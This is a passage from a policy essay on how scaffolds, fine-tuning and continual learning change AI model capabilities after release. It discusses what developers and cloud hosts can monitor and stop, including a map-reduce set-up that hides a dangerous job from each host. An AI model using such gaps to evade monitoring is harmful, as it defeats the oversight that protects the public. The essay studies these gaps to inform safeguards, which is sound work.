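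Gringras therefore proposes that designers evaluate the model, prompt and scaffold as a single unit. Before release, a model meant for use in agents should be tested in at least one scaffold that splits up tasks, and auditors should check that safety instructions reach every part of the work. Results should appear in a grid of set-ups and types of safety, because a single overall score was too unreliable to support a release decision.

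This is good advice for a finished product, whose scaffold and prompts are known, but it is much harder to apply to a model that anyone can build on. With 100 models and 50 scaffolds, there are 5,000 combinations. Running six benchmarks on each would cost up to $30 million at the earlier limit of $1,000 per run, even without varying the prompts. The study also used simple scaffolds without web search and didn't test for dangers such as cyberattacks or weapons. Its results support testing combinations, but they don't show who should carry the duties when a combination fails.

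### What a developer can see and stop

A developer's view of outside scaffolds depends on whose computers run the model.

| | Hosted by the developer | Hosted by a partner | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Requests, replies and computing used by each account, within privacy limits | Whatever the contract provides, perhaps only totals | Nothing, unless users share it |
| Fine-tuning | Training data and the resulting weights, if it happens on the developer's servers | Depends on the contract | Only versions that people publish |
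| What the developer can stop | An account, a tool or all access | Access through the partner, if the contract allows it | New downloads from its own page |

Suppose M is a hosted model and a customer runs the new scaffold on it. Each turn of the loop sends M's developer a request containing the scaffold's instructions, its list of tools and the work so far. Wang and colleagues recorded this kind of information with software placed between their models and scaffolds, and could use it to reconstruct how an attempt had unfolded. They still needed hidden answer keys to know whether most attempts had succeeded. A developer that reads its logs can likewise see that a customer has built an elaborate agent, but can't tell from them that the agent scores 65.

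A developer can learn even less from the volume of requests. A customer that makes five attempts at each of 1,000 tasks sends as many requests as one that makes a single attempt at each of 5,000. A scaffold can also spread a job over several companies' models. In the map-reduce set-up that Gringras tested, each worker received only its own part of the question, so a company hosting one worker could see only a harmless-looking fragment of a dangerous job.

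Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is easier to examine. The developer has the training data and the new weights, so it can run the fine-tuned version through its usual tests before the customer gets access, but it may not know which scaffold the customer will add afterwards. If the customer fine-tunes an open-weight model on rented machines, the model's developer sees neither the fine-tuning nor the scaffold.

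When a partner hosts the model, the cloud company may have the records while the model's developer has the knowledge to interpret them. According to Goemans and colleagues, cloud companies could verify who their customers are, scan requests automatically and keep detailed logs only when a scan finds signs of misuse, or look for unusual amounts of computing. Combining these methods would work better than relying on one. A suspicious request together with a jump in computing might justify a closer look, unless the customer had a verified legitimate purpose.

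Goemans and colleagues caution that privacy law and contracts limit what companies may read, and that heavy computing use may soon be too common to stand out. Customers who rent hardware and run a model themselves are harder still to monitor without intruding on confidential work. A practical first step for M's developer would be a contract that requires its partner to report large gains and confirmed misuse, without handing over every customer's data.

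OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that can run many companies' models, shows how much the form of release matters. If a user connects it to a hosted model, the model's developer receives the requests and could recognise OpenClaw by its standard instructions and tool descriptions. The developer could then limit the number of requests, refuse certain tool calls or close accounts. Users could respond by rewriting the instructions or switching to another model.

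If OpenClaw runs an open-weight model, none of those controls is available. Wang and colleagues ran all five of their models on their own servers, and ran some of the models inside OpenClaw. The developers of Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS could learn the results only because the researchers published them.

A developer of any kind of model can download OpenClaw's public code and use it to test its model, but the test might falsely reassure the developer, because the same model can do better with another tool. In the search through patient histories, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 found the right answer 57% of the time in OpenClaw and 78% in Claude Code.

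Public leaderboards and code also show only what people choose to publish. ARC Prize's community list gives each scaffold's name, score, cost and date, which is enough for a developer to decide what to test next. But a security company that builds a private scaffold around M has no reason to list it there. If the company runs M on its own machines, its employees may be the only people who know about the gain.

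Developers can try to forecast gains they can't observe. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is more promising for extra computing, where gains sometimes follow a regular curve, than for scaffolds. A forecast might justify a wider safety margin at release, but the developer still wouldn't know when a particular company had reached 65.

### Models that keep learning

In the cases so far, either someone changed M's weights or nobody did. Continual learning, in which a model updates its weights from the material it processes in use, would make that distinction less clear. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025), Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use as people do. Partial versions existed. The coding company Cursor updated one of its models several times a day, and several labs' products stored information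 about a user and used it in later conversations.

Small experiments have gone further, with systems that improve with use. One entry from May 2026 on ARC Prize's community list keeps its learned weights from game to game and scored 63.1% on the public games. Another, from June, learns through its scaffold, which rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills after studying earlier attempts, and scored 20.5%. A law based on changes to weights would cover only the May entry.

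Wilf-Townsend gives an example in which responsibility is hard to place. A developer trains a model that doesn't discriminate by race. A software company retrains it for insurance work and sells it to an insurance agent, whose daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the final change without intending it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer knows how to test for such changes but may never have seen this copy. The software company is somewhere between the agent and the developer, and it chose to sell a model that could change in this way.

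Capability could also drift. A pharmaceutical company might use M for a year and unintentionally teach its copy skills useful for making weapons. Goemans and colleagues add that a model might lose its safety training by accident, or because a user deliberately fed it harmful material. An audit from January would then be out of date. Wilf-Townsend points out that there could be at least as many models as users, and that rules for companies would also work less well if the important changes happened after a model left the company.

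It would become unclear whether to add up the compute used by different copies of a model. Suppose ten million users each have a copy of M, and each copy uses 3×10^17 operations to learn during a year. Together they use 3×10^24, which would take M from 8×10^24 to 1.1×10^25, above the EU threshold, but each copy's own total would barely change. If M's developer merged all the lessons into one shared model on its own servers, there would be a good case for adding up the compute, because the developer would be training M with its users' data. If the copies learned separately on users' own computers, each user might count as having done the training, although the developer wrote the software that did it.

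A developer that hosts the copies could save a version before each round of learning. If a copy became dangerous, the developer could run the old and new versions on the same tests, find the round that caused the change and restore the earlier weights. That would require it to store and sometimes inspect what individual customers had taught their models, which would clearly intrude on their privacy. For copies on users' own machines, the original release might be the only earlier version left. Comparing it with the changed copy would show that the model had changed, but not which round of learning caused the change.
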